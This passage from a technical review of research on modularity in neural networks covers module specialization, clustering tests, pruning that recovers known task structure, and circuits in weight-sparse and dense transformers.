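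With separate readouts, the module with the largest output value determines the answer, and the networks often came to use one module for nearly all answers. This happened more in networks with more connections between the modules. The dominant module has to identify both digits, so the specialization score falls. Béna and Goodman note that this could also be called specialization, since one module determines the answer and the other supplies context, but their measures do not detect it.

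The training method may encourage this outcome. Only the module that gave the answer receives a direct correction, while the other module learns through the few connections between them. A module that gets slightly ahead would therefore receive more training and pull further ahead.

Competition can have the opposite effect if training keeps one module from taking over. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided layers of an image classifier into 4, 8 or 16 modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest response stayed active. They added two terms to the loss, neither of which uses the class labels. One rewards a clear choice of module for each image, and the other rewards even use of the modules across images.

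On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, these networks were within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's accuracy. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as they would by chance. The choice of module carried much more information about the class than in networks trained to concentrate their weights inside predefined groups. Some specialization is expected, since the added terms reward a consistent link between images and modules. It is less obvious that the modules would follow meaningful categories, although images in the same category also tend to look alike.

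In this method, the set of neurons active for each image is sparse, while the weights are unconstrained. When Rossigneux and Haroun left all modules active during training, the modules still became associated with particular classes, but they relied on one another and did not work well alone. Modules can thus specialize without becoming independent, which matters for studying them one at a time.

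### Specialization changes while the network runs

A recurrent network computes its answer over several steps, so a module may be specialized at one step but not the next. Béna and Goodman measured this in networks with separate inputs and a shared readout.

When the pictures stayed the same at every step and the modules had many connections, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then remained level. The researchers suspected that later exchanges added little because all the information was available from the start. To test this, they mixed other pictures into the input as noise that changed at every step, so that each step brought new information about the digits. Specialization in highly connected networks now continued to fall after the first drop, especially when the noise was strong.

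In another experiment, each digit emerged from pure noise at a random moment. Before either digit appeared, neither module was specialized. When the first digit appeared, the module that received it specialized in it, and the other module also began to represent it. Once both digits were visible, each module first specialized in its own digit, and then specialization declined. These changes happened faster in networks with more connections between the modules.

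The weights and Q stay the same throughout these changes, so no score based on the weights alone can detect them. Measuring function only once can also mislead, because two modules that look unspecialized at the last step may have performed separate functions earlier.

Function and structure can also develop at different times during training. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks trained to reduce how much the activity of one group of neurons reveals about another's. The networks performed well and developed clear functional modularity but only moderate structural modularity. Functional differences, measured from correlations in activity, appeared before the modules in the weights. The paper suggests that specialization therefore probably drives changes in structure. But the training objective acted directly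 on activity, so it is unsurprising that activity changed first, and a penalty on weights might reverse the order.

### Why a small leak can prevent specialization

Theory offers one reason why near-complete separation may be necessary. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) worked out how linear networks learn when they can solve a task in two ways. One simple case has eight objects, each with three two-valued features, such as size, shape and colour, and a unique marker, such as its position. The network must report some of the features and identify the object.

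The network can report an object's colour by using the colour input, or by memorizing the colour that goes with each marker. Only the first method works for objects the network has never encountered, and it takes fewer examples to learn. Three examples are enough if their features are linearly independent, and four randomly chosen examples are enough 91% of the time. Learning the whole task, including the markers, requires all eight examples.

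Jarvis and colleagues prove that a dense network trained by gradient descent never relies on the features alone in any dataset of this family. It learns the strongest patterns of correlation between inputs and outputs, which include both the features and the markers. With n features and one marker of size 1 per object, their formulas imply that the markers contribute 1/(2ⁿ + 1) of the answer, or one ninth for three features.

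Separate hidden layers for the features and the object's identity do not solve the problem if both layers still receive all the inputs. The network uses only the features if one module receives only the features and produces only the feature outputs. If some of the markers also reach that module, it again learns a mixture.

A sparsity penalty could change this result. Suppose a linear network outputs colour, coded as +1 or −1, and a share s of that output comes from the markers. The network then needs a weight of size 1 − s on the colour input and a weight of size s on each of the eight markers.

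Sum of squared weights: (1 − s)² + 8s², lowest at s = 1/9

Sum of absolute weights: (1 − s) + 8s, lowest at s = 0

The first minimum is the solution that gradient descent finds without a penalty. An L1 penalty on these weights would instead favour dropping the markers completely, because the penalty is smaller for one input that applies to every object than for eight inputs that each apply to one. In this example, penalising connections would have the same effect as dividing the network in advance, as Jarvis and colleagues do. They did not test this, and they leave the role of sparsity to future work. The calculation also depends on the colour being available as a single input, the same condition that helped L1 in the copying example and the polynomial task.

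They did test the effect of dividing a network on images. A convolutional network received three MNIST digits side by side, forming a number from 0 to 999. It had to identify each digit separately and the whole number out of 1,000 possibilities. In a single dense network, the error on the separate digits could not fall fully until the error on the whole number was also low. In a network split into two parallel streams, one for each kind of output, the stream for separate digits had almost no error on training or test images. No other combination of network and output generalized well.

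Both streams received the same images, so the network was divided only on the output side. According to the linear theory, this is not enough for a fully systematic solution, but it worked well in practice. Under the theory, a solution is not fully systematic if it depends at all on the wrong information, even if that dependence is too small to affect accuracy.

Jarvis and colleagues give an example of how correlations in data could keep a module from learning its intended function. A module meant to detect the colour red may learn something else if many of its red images also contain a Ferrari logo. Sparsity would help here only if it removed the connections that carry the logo and kept those that carry the colour, so removing connections at random would not help.

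### Modules chosen in advance

In the two-module experiments, the researchers chose the boundary between the modules. The results are therefore evidence about whether structural modules become specialized, and they cannot show that sparsity would have produced the modules. Béna and Goodman note that in studies that penalized connections, including brain-inspired modular training, modules appeared only when something else was added to the penalty. They consider it an open question whether such simple pressures can produce both structure and specialization.

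The networks are also tiny, and their task suits the hypothesis unusually well because it splits into two equal halves that need to share only one bit. A network can in principle solve it with almost no connections between its modules. If sub-tasks needed to exchange more information, the extreme sparsity that kept the modules specialized would prevent the network from solving the task.

Finally, all three measures compare one whole module with the other, so they would miss specialization that lies along combinations of neurons from both, such as sums and differences. Saha and colleagues had already revealed such specialization in their tanh networks with a rotation, and the score rose further, to 0.47, when they also allowed combinations that were not at right angles. In the two-module networks with separate inputs, such a mixture can arise only through the connections between modules, so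 it is most likely in densely connected networks, which also have the lowest specialization scores.

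## Whether the clusters match parts of the task

Béna and Goodman set the boundary between their modules before training, whereas a clustering algorithm determines the boundary itself. Filan (2024) acknowledges in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that his n-cut experiments did not check whether the clusters carry out distinct sub-tasks.

It is difficult to check whether clusters match parts of the task because nobody knows in advance what an image classifier's sub-tasks are. Researchers can look for indirect signs that a cluster performs a distinct function, or train networks on artificial tasks whose parts they know.

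### Signs that a cluster has a job

Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, later retitled *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for indirect signs that clusters match parts of the task. They started from an ideal modular network, in which every sub-task is necessary and belongs to a single group of neurons that does nothing else. Removing a group would therefore lower the network's accuracy, which they call importance. The neurons in a group would also respond to the same features of the input, which they call coherence.

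They clustered the neurons by their weights, as in the n-cut experiments, and separately by their activity. For the activity clusters, they linked neurons by the squared rank correlation of their activity across many images, so two neurons that always change in opposite directions count as closely linked. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

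To measure a group's importance, they set all the weights into and out of it to zero and recorded how far test accuracy fell. They measured coherence in two ways. The first used the same ablation and subtracted the smallest fall in accuracy for any class from the largest. This difference is high if a group matters for some classes but not others. For the second, they adjusted the pixels of an image to make the group's total activity, ignoring sign, as high as possible. If a single image can strongly excite the whole group, its neurons probably respond to similar things.

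They ranked each group among its random counterparts and tested whether high ranks were more common than chance. A minority of groups can decide this test. If five groups out of twenty beat all their random counterparts, the result is significant at the 5% level even when the other fifteen rank in the middle. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect size for the average group:

effect = 2x/(x + μ)

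Here x is the group's score and μ is the average score of its random counterparts. An effect of 1 means x equals μ, 1.2 means x is about one and a half times μ, and 0.68 means x is about half of μ. The table gives the effects for clusters found in the network as a whole.

| Network | Accuracy drop | Spread across classes | Response to best image | Response to best image, clusters from activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
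| MLP, MNIST | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.25 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.96 | – | – |

The first three columns of figures are for clusters found from the weights. In all five networks that Hod and colleagues tested by ablation, significantly more of these clusters ranked high in importance than chance would predict. But the average cluster was more important than a random group only in the MLP and VGG-16. So clustering finds some groups that are unusually important, along with many that are not.

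The low average in the CIFAR-10 network may be a side effect of its training, which combined dropout with an L2 penalty. L2 can leave some neurons nearly dead, and a clustering algorithm would tend to put these in groups of their own. Removing such a group would barely affect the network's performance. In VGGs trained without dropout or L2, the effect was 1.03 instead of 0.68, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

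Hod and colleagues used the VGGs trained without dropout or L2 to address a different concern, that a cluster might consist of neurons that all do the same thing, so that removing it removes a function along with all its backups. Dropout encourages this duplication. The clusters in the VGGs trained without dropout were no less important on average, so duplication is probably not the whole explanation for the positive results.

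### Not one cluster per class

The results for individual classes suggest that clusters do not each recognize one class, such as dogs or cars. In every network, removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. In the MLP and VGG-16, removing a cluster also did more damage. The CIFAR-10 network was a partial exception, because an unusually large number of its clusters ranked high for damaging some classes more than others, although the average was very low.

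The clusters may still have specific functions. A group of neurons that detects curves or fur, for example, would matter for many classes at once. The test with optimized images allows for such features, and in that test the clusters from the ImageNet networks did somewhat better than random groups. The effect for VGG-19 was 1.06, which corresponds to a response about 13% stronger.

The much higher figure of 1.33 for the CIFAR-10 network is less informative because it comes from clusters based on activity. The method grouped neurons that respond to the same images and then checked whether one image could excite them together, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Clusters based on weights provide a real test, since the algorithm has no information about how the neurons respond. They scored only 0.87 in the same network.

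Filan reports that VGGs trained this way are more clusterable than their shuffles only if they are also pruned. Hod and colleagues did not prune theirs, so the weight clusters may have done poorly because there was little structure to find. But networks with a larger gap in n-cut do not reliably have more important clusters. The pretrained ResNet-18 had a larger gap than VGG-16, yet its average cluster was slightly less important than a random group.

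The clearest match between clusters and parts of a task came from networks that add two digits shown side by side. Hod and colleagues trained MLPs on this task, which was also used in the n-cut experiments, and drew a picture of each first-layer cluster by correlating its neurons with the input pixels. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups of neurons were less selective. The networks had therefore begun to process the digits separately, at least in their first layer. In this case, the researchers knew the parts of the task and could recognize them in the pictures.

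Hod and colleagues tested only dense networks, so their results don't show how pruning affects what clusters do. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* examined how much each module of a pruned MLP matters for performance, but presented the analysis as exploratory.

### Tracing paths in tasks with known parts

In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tested pruned networks on tasks they had built. Most of the tasks were Boolean functions, which turn one list of zeros and ones into another. They drew each function as a graph of logical operations such as AND and OR, so they knew which parts of the computation were separate and which were shared. They trained MLPs on every possible input, with some noise added.

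Their simplest function has four inputs and four outputs. The outputs y₁ and y₂ depend only on the inputs x₁ and x₂, and y₃ and y₄ depend only on x₃ and x₄. In a dense network, the same number of paths leads from every input to every output, so counting paths reveals nothing. Patil and colleagues instead multiplied the absolute weights along each path and added up the products:

π(i, j) = Σ |w₁| · |w₂| · … · |wₘ|

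The sum runs over all paths from input i to output j, and w₁ to wₘ are the weights along one path. If the network computes the two halves of the task separately, π should be much smaller from x₁ to y₃ than from x₁ to y₁. The test was whether the average π from x₁ and x₂ was significantly lower to the outputs of the other half than to the outputs of their own half. The same test was run for x₃ and x₄.

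This test covered nine dense networks, with one to three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 neurons, all of which had learned the function perfectly. The three networks with one hidden layer passed and the six deeper ones failed.

The failures are weaker evidence of mixing than they may seem, because the test is harder to pass in deeper networks. Suppose that in every layer, connections between the two halves are on average half as strong as connections within a half. With one hidden layer, the path weight to the wrong outputs is 80% of that to the right ones. This rises to 93% with two hidden layers and 98% with three, even though each layer separates the halves equally well. Each comparison also has only four values on each side, so a difference of a few per cent would be very hard to detect.

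The measure also ignores signs. If one path carries +0.5 and another carries −0.5 between the same input and output, the two can cancel out, but π adds their absolute values to get 1. A deep dense network could therefore keep the halves functionally separate and still fail the test.

Patil and colleagues then pruned the networks. They removed a small percentage of the connections with the lowest weights, retrained the network for as long as the first time, and repeated this until it could no longer match the dense network's accuracy. Then they went back to the last successful version and halved the size of the cut. They stopped when the next cut would have been smaller than a single connection. The final sparsity therefore depends on the task, whereas Filan and colleagues fixed it at 90%.

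After this pruning, the networks passed the test at every depth. If every path from x₁ to y₃ is gone, y₃ cannot depend on x₁. Structure is better evidence of function here than it was in Béna and Goodman's networks when both modules received both digits.

### Why shared parts need fewer neurons

Removing connections was not enough when several outputs shared part of the computation. In another of the functions, three operations each use all four inputs. Two further operations combine the results of those three, and each supplies eight of the sixteen outputs. To compute this function, a network needs only three neurons in its first hidden layer and two in its second, and Patil and colleagues confirmed that a network of that size can learn it.

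To see whether larger networks found this solution, the researchers counted the smallest number of neurons in each layer that carried 90% of the total path weight. In dense networks the count was close to the full width of the layer, however wide it was. After connection pruning, the count in the second hidden layer fell to two in most trials, which matches the solution. In the first layer it fell a lot but stayed above the three neurons the solution uses.

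Patil and colleagues suggest that the early rounds of pruning take some connections away from every neuron. A single neuron can perform an operation that uses all four inputs only if it has all four connections. If every neuron has already lost one, the network has to spread the operation across several neurons. Nothing rewards using fewer neurons, so there is no pressure to remove the extra ones later.

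They therefore removed whole neurons first. For each hidden neuron, they estimated how much the loss would change if its activity were zero, using

score = |∂L/∂a · a|

where L is the loss and a is the neuron's activity. They removed the neurons with the lowest scores, retrained, and continued for as long as accuracy held. This left a few neurons that still had all their connections to one another. Pruning the connections afterwards then revealed the links between the parts of the task, and the networks passed both the test for separate inputs and the test for shared parts.

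### From a pruned network to a set of modules

The next step is to find the modules without using knowledge of the task. Take the function with two separate halves, and suppose that four hidden neurons remain after pruning. The neurons h₁ and h₂ connect x₁ and x₂ to y₁ and y₂, and h₃ and h₄ connect x₃ and x₄ to y₃ and y₄. The procedure then works as follows:

1. For each neuron, the program lists the later neurons it can reach. Both x₁ and x₂ can reach h₁, h₂, y₁ and y₂, while x₃ and x₄ can reach the other four.
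2. It measures how different these lists are within a layer. The distance between x₁ and x₂ is 0 because their lists are identical, and the distance between x₁ and x₃ is 1 because theirs have nothing in common.
3. It groups the neurons of the layer and compares the distances inside groups with what chance would give, using a formula like the one for Q. Here a lower score is better. Two groups score −0.5 and three score −0.375, so the program chooses two.
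4. It checks whether the two groups should really be one. By chance, they would be expected to share two of the eight later neurons. They share none, so they stay apart.
5. It merges groups in neighbouring layers if at least 90% of the connections leaving the first group go to the second, and at least 90% of those entering the second come from the first. All the connections from x₁ and x₂ go to h₁ and h₂, so these merge, and the outputs y₁ and y₂ join them.

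The result is two modules, one for each half of the task. For the function with shared operations, the first group of three neurons sends half its connections to each of the two neurons in the next layer. Neither share reaches 90%, so the group remains a separate module, and the program places it below the two modules that use it.

### How often the method finds the right structure

Patil and colleagues tested this procedure on four functions, using 36 networks for each that varied in width, depth and random starting weights. One function had no separable or shared parts, so the correct result was a single module. The success rate was high when the network was deeper than the function's graph.

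Networks that were too shallow merged parts that should have been separate. In one function, two separate sub-functions fed a shared intermediate one, which fed two output sub-functions. Shallow networks kept the inputs separate but combined everything after them into one module. Success also fell when few outputs used a shared part, perhaps because computing that part only once then saves little.

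The method was also less reliable when two sub-functions used many of the same inputs. The hidden neurons then often ended up in a single module. Pruning neurons may contribute to this, because it favors intermediate results that both sub-functions can use. A penalty on connections can also encourage this kind of sharing.

Many unsuccessful networks had found another valid way to compute the function, so their failures are hard to count as errors. In the examples that Patil and colleagues show, these alternatives needed two to six more connections than the intended graph. When each output sub-function was used only once, several graphs had the same number of operations and connections. Even a fully known Boolean function may therefore not have one correct set of parts.

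They also used two tasks based on MNIST. In the easier one, the network received two images and classified both digits, using ten separate outputs for each. Of 36 networks, 33 split into two completely separate modules. This is strong evidence that pruning can produce a clean division on image data. However, the task consists of two unrelated problems, so connections between them would not help the network.

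In the harder task, the network had to combine the two digits, which ranged from 0 to 7, by treating each as three bits and computing three Boolean functions of the bits. The method found the three output modules in most cases, but it found the two image modules only in deeper networks. In the middle layers, it usually put all the neurons into one module instead of dividing them between the images and the outputs. Patil and colleagues think the networks may not have been deep enough, although all of them reached 98% accuracy.

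The method also needs a lot of tuning. For each network in the Boolean experiments, 14 step sizes were tried for pruning neurons and five for pruning connections, and the sparsest result was kept. The merging threshold was 90% for the Boolean functions but 60% for the MNIST tasks. A lower threshold merges groups more easily, and someone who did not know a task's structure would have no obvious way to choose one.

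### Concept detectors in a pruned classifier

For photographs, there is no graph of the correct sub-functions to compare the clusters with. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) uses a list of human concepts instead. It tests whether pruning makes individual neurons easier to interpret by removing unneeded connections, or harder because the remaining connections have to carry more information.

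Network dissection compares a neuron's activity with images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. It marks the places where the neuron's activity is in its highest 0.5%, then divides the overlap between the marked places and a concept's labelled pixels by the total area that either covers. The neuron counts as a detector for that concept if the result is above 0.05. This standard is lenient, since a neuron can qualify even if most of the marked area lies outside the concept.

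Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, by removing the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each round. After each round they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network, so it could learn a different solution. They examined 2,048 neurons near the end of the network, in three copies with different starting weights. Pruning removed connections but no neurons, so the sparse networks could in principle have had as many detectors as the dense ones.

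The number of detectors and the number of different concepts they detected stayed level until only 16.8% of the weights remained. With further pruning, both declined gradually, as did accuracy, and detectors for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than those for simpler concepts. Pruning therefore did not reduce this kind of interpretability until it also reduced accuracy, but it never increased the number of detectors.

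Many neurons also kept their roles. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected some concept. About 70% of those, or a little over half of the original detectors, detected the same concept as before.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that removing unneeded weights makes individual neurons correspond more closely to human concepts, but it does not rule out an effect of pruning on modules. Pruning could make a network more modular by removing connections between unrelated detectors, while leaving the detectors and their counts unchanged. Dissection also examines one neuron at a time, so it would miss concepts represented by combinations of neurons.

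### Why the evidence from photographs is weaker

The tasks, the pruning or the way of measuring success could explain why results were good with Boolean functions but mixed with photographs. Patil and colleagues mostly used tasks with separate inputs or clearly shared parts, and their results got worse when the inputs overlapped. In a photograph, any object can appear at any pixel, so the inputs of any two sub-tasks overlap almost completely. If this overlap explains the difference, wiring clusters should match the parts of a task less well in image classifiers even with ideal pruning.

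But Patil and colleagues also pruned much more thoroughly, removing neurons as well as connections until further pruning would have reduced accuracy, while Hod and colleagues did not prune at all. A known graph also gives a definite standard of success, whereas importance and coherence are only indirect signs. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot identify a group's sub-task and recommend using the tests to choose groups for closer study. Ablating the clusters of one classifier before and after pruning would help separate these explanations.

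Later studies disagree about how clusterable ordinary image classifiers are. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that classifiers up to the scale of ImageNet are often highly clusterable and specialized, while Golechha and colleagues call pretrained models "highly unclusterable". Both descriptions can be true, because a network such as the pretrained VGG-16 can be clearly more clusterable than shuffled versions of itself even though most of the average group's connection strength leads to other groups.

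## Sparse weights and separable circuits in language models

Patil and colleagues could check the modules they found because they had designed the tasks. Nobody can list all the subtasks a language model performs, but researchers can choose one narrow behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark, and look for the smallest circuit that produces it. Gao and colleagues tested whether these circuits are smaller when the model has few nonzero weights.

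### Training with a shrinking number of weights

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of text) from the ones before it. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is called a channel. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP layers, as in a vision transformer.

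Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after each update. They kept the same share of weights in every matrix and usually lowered it linearly to its target over the first half of training. They also applied the limit to the biases and the token embedding matrix. Every neuron kept at least four nonzero weights, so fewer neurons fell out of use. Activations were also mildly sparse, because at many points in the network only the largest quarter of the values could pass.

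The researchers could widen a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Each neuron in a wider model then has fewer connections on average, and there are more places where those connections can form during training.

### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string.

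For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could do it. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention layer, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search works as follows:

1. Each node gets a number between −1 and 1, and the node stays in the circuit if its number is positive.
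2. The program adjusts these numbers to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. The weights of the model do not change. Like the L0 norm, an on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the program substitutes that of a smooth curve.
3. It then looks for the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

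The removed nodes are mean-ablated, or fixed at their average activity over the training data. They can no longer carry information about the prompt, but the other nodes still receive a typical input from them.

### A circuit for closing strings

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, and the circuit handles it in four steps:

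1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to this token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key, which determines how much attention a token receives. It uses the second signal as its value, which is the information that the head copies.
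3. At the end of the string, the head's query, which it compares with the keys, is a positive constant. The head therefore attends mostly to the opening mark and copies its type.
4. A positive result raises the probability of a double closing mark, and a negative result raises that of a single one.

Gao and colleagues also worked out how a model determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a row in a list. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. With this mechanism, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability, which is good evidence that the circuit describes something the full model does.

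### Smaller circuits at a high cost

When a sparse and a dense model had the same loss on the training data, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. Removing only the circuit for a task severely reduced the model's performance on that task.

Sparser models had smaller circuits but were worse at predicting code. With the number of nonzero weights held constant, wider models had smaller circuits and were better at predicting code.

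Part of the 16-fold difference may arise because Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by counting edges. In a dense model, a circuit that keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read from them has 100 edges between them. A circuit with the same 20 nodes in a sparse model would have far fewer, because most of those weights are zero.

A replication that counted nodes suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The sparse models were 8 to 32 times as wide as the dense one, which gave the circuit search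 many more nodes to choose from.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units, which can skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues expect that such models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

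They therefore tried to use sparse models to study existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The dense model must carry a corresponding signal, but the experiment does not show that a separate circuit produces it.

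### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

Drori's main concern is that the search can assemble a circuit that the full model does not use. To test this, Drori made up a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time, so the search can produce behaviour that the model never learned. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed only about 10 nodes.

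Another experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the correct pronoun matches the first name's gender. The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits relied on the second name and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of such sentences right, so it cannot have been relying on that rule.

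One reason is that transformers rescale their activity before the output. If a circuit keeps only a few of the nodes that push toward the right answer, the rescaling amplifies their small contribution. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

These experiments set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because that gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that using averages (mean ablation) would have given more faithful circuits, but they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The problem may therefore be less serious in the circuits that Gao and colleagues found, and their successful prediction about long lists supports this for one of those circuits.

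### When a small circuit is a module

A small circuit can still share most of its nodes with other circuits. Suppose twenty tasks each have a circuit of ten nodes. The circuits could share no nodes, or they could all share the same eight and differ only in the other two. The average size is ten either way, but in the second case removing one circuit would probably disable all twenty tasks.

One could tell these cases apart by measuring how many nodes the circuits of different tasks share, and how much removing one task's circuit harms performance on the other tasks. Showing that a circuit is necessary for its own task is not enough, because general-purpose nodes would also be necessary. Neither Gao and colleagues nor the 2026 follow-up studies appear to have made these measurements for weight-sparse models.

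Some indirect evidence exists on how isolated these circuits are, but it is mixed. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. The other 32, or 78%, lead elsewhere in the network. That is similar to the share in the pruned MNIST networks, although the MNIST share is weighted by connection strength. The bracket circuit is far less isolated. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, while the simplified version of the circuit has four edges.

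These connections may matter little, or they may serve related behaviours. But Gao and colleagues also report that concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Only some of the nodes in the string circuit respond to a single thing across all the training data.

The missing tests should be feasible, because Gao and colleagues have published their sparse models and pruned circuits. Drori's results suggest also measuring the overlap between circuits found by repeated searches for the same task. If those circuits differ, the overlap between circuits for two different tasks means little without that baseline.

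### What single weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as when the current token is a digit.

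They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, which must recover at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring the weight everywhere else must recover at most 25%, and the rule must apply to no more than half of all positions. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that reliably met these criteria on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
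|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, since those models have the same architecture and training text. Part of the gap may arise because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one has a smaller effect that is harder to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects had reliable rules, while the dense models had hardly any weights with large effects.

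In one neuron that responds to numbers, the nine input weights had their own rules, such as one for two-digit numbers and another for three-digit numbers. The connections into a neuron can therefore be more specialized than the neuron. However, a weight that matters only for digits may still be used in every task that involves digits, so a clear rule does not make the weight part of a separate module.

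### Circuits in dense language models

Researchers have also tested dense models for overlap between circuits and damage to other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models with two to four billion parameters each on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples.

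They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons. They also estimated effects by two methods, so each cell of the table has two figures.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

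When circuits were built from large parts, different tasks had mostly the same circuits, and removing any of them did similar damage. Removing circuits built from single neurons did damage that was much more specific to the task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. In one exception, removing the neuron circuit for a task about identifying the right name in a sentence had no effect on that task.

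The neuron circuits of unrelated tasks barely overlapped, but this is weaker evidence of specialization than the difference in damage. A median of 3.9% in the first row implies that a task circuit contains less than 1% of the model's neurons, and two sets that small would rarely overlap even if chosen at random.

The nodes that Gao and colleagues use are about as fine as single neurons, and at that level dense models already have circuits that are fairly specific to their tasks. Given these results, finding task-specific circuits in a weight-sparse model would not be enough to show that sparsity caused them. The circuits would have to be more specific than those of a dense model on the same test.

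The choice of method matters here too. For large parts, the two methods found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one of the methods found circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dense model's computation can be described as sparsely using its ordinary MLP neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to break activity down into a few active units at a time. This is another reason not to assume that dense models are hopelessly tangled.

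### Narrow models made by pruning

If a model's skills occupied separate neurons, one could make a specialist model by deleting the neurons used for the other skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this first in small networks. Each network learned two unrelated families of tasks. Each task was to report whether certain input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The hardest task in each family combined three simpler ones.

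They removed the neurons that mattered least for the hardest task in the first family, then briefly retrained the network on that task. Even after they had removed as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on this task, retraining could often restore some performance on the second family. In other networks, which differed only in their random initialization, the second skill was gone. The two skills were often entangled by default, but the degree of entanglement varied by chance.

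To gather a skill into fewer neurons, they added a penalty called the group lasso:

R = Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron)

The outer sum runs over the neurons. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight of 3 and one outgoing weight of 4, so its penalty is 5. Two copies of the neuron, with every weight divided by √2, would together compute the same function, but their total penalty would be about 7.07. An ordinary L2 penalty would be 25 in both cases. The group lasso therefore favours using one neuron over splitting the same computation between two.

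After 10,000 further training steps with this penalty, the researchers could remove more neurons without harming the first skill, and they could not recover the second at any level of pruning. But the extra training used only examples of the first skill, so nothing protected the second. The experiment demonstrates a way to erase an unwanted skill, but it does not show that the penalty would sort two skills into separate neurons if training required both.

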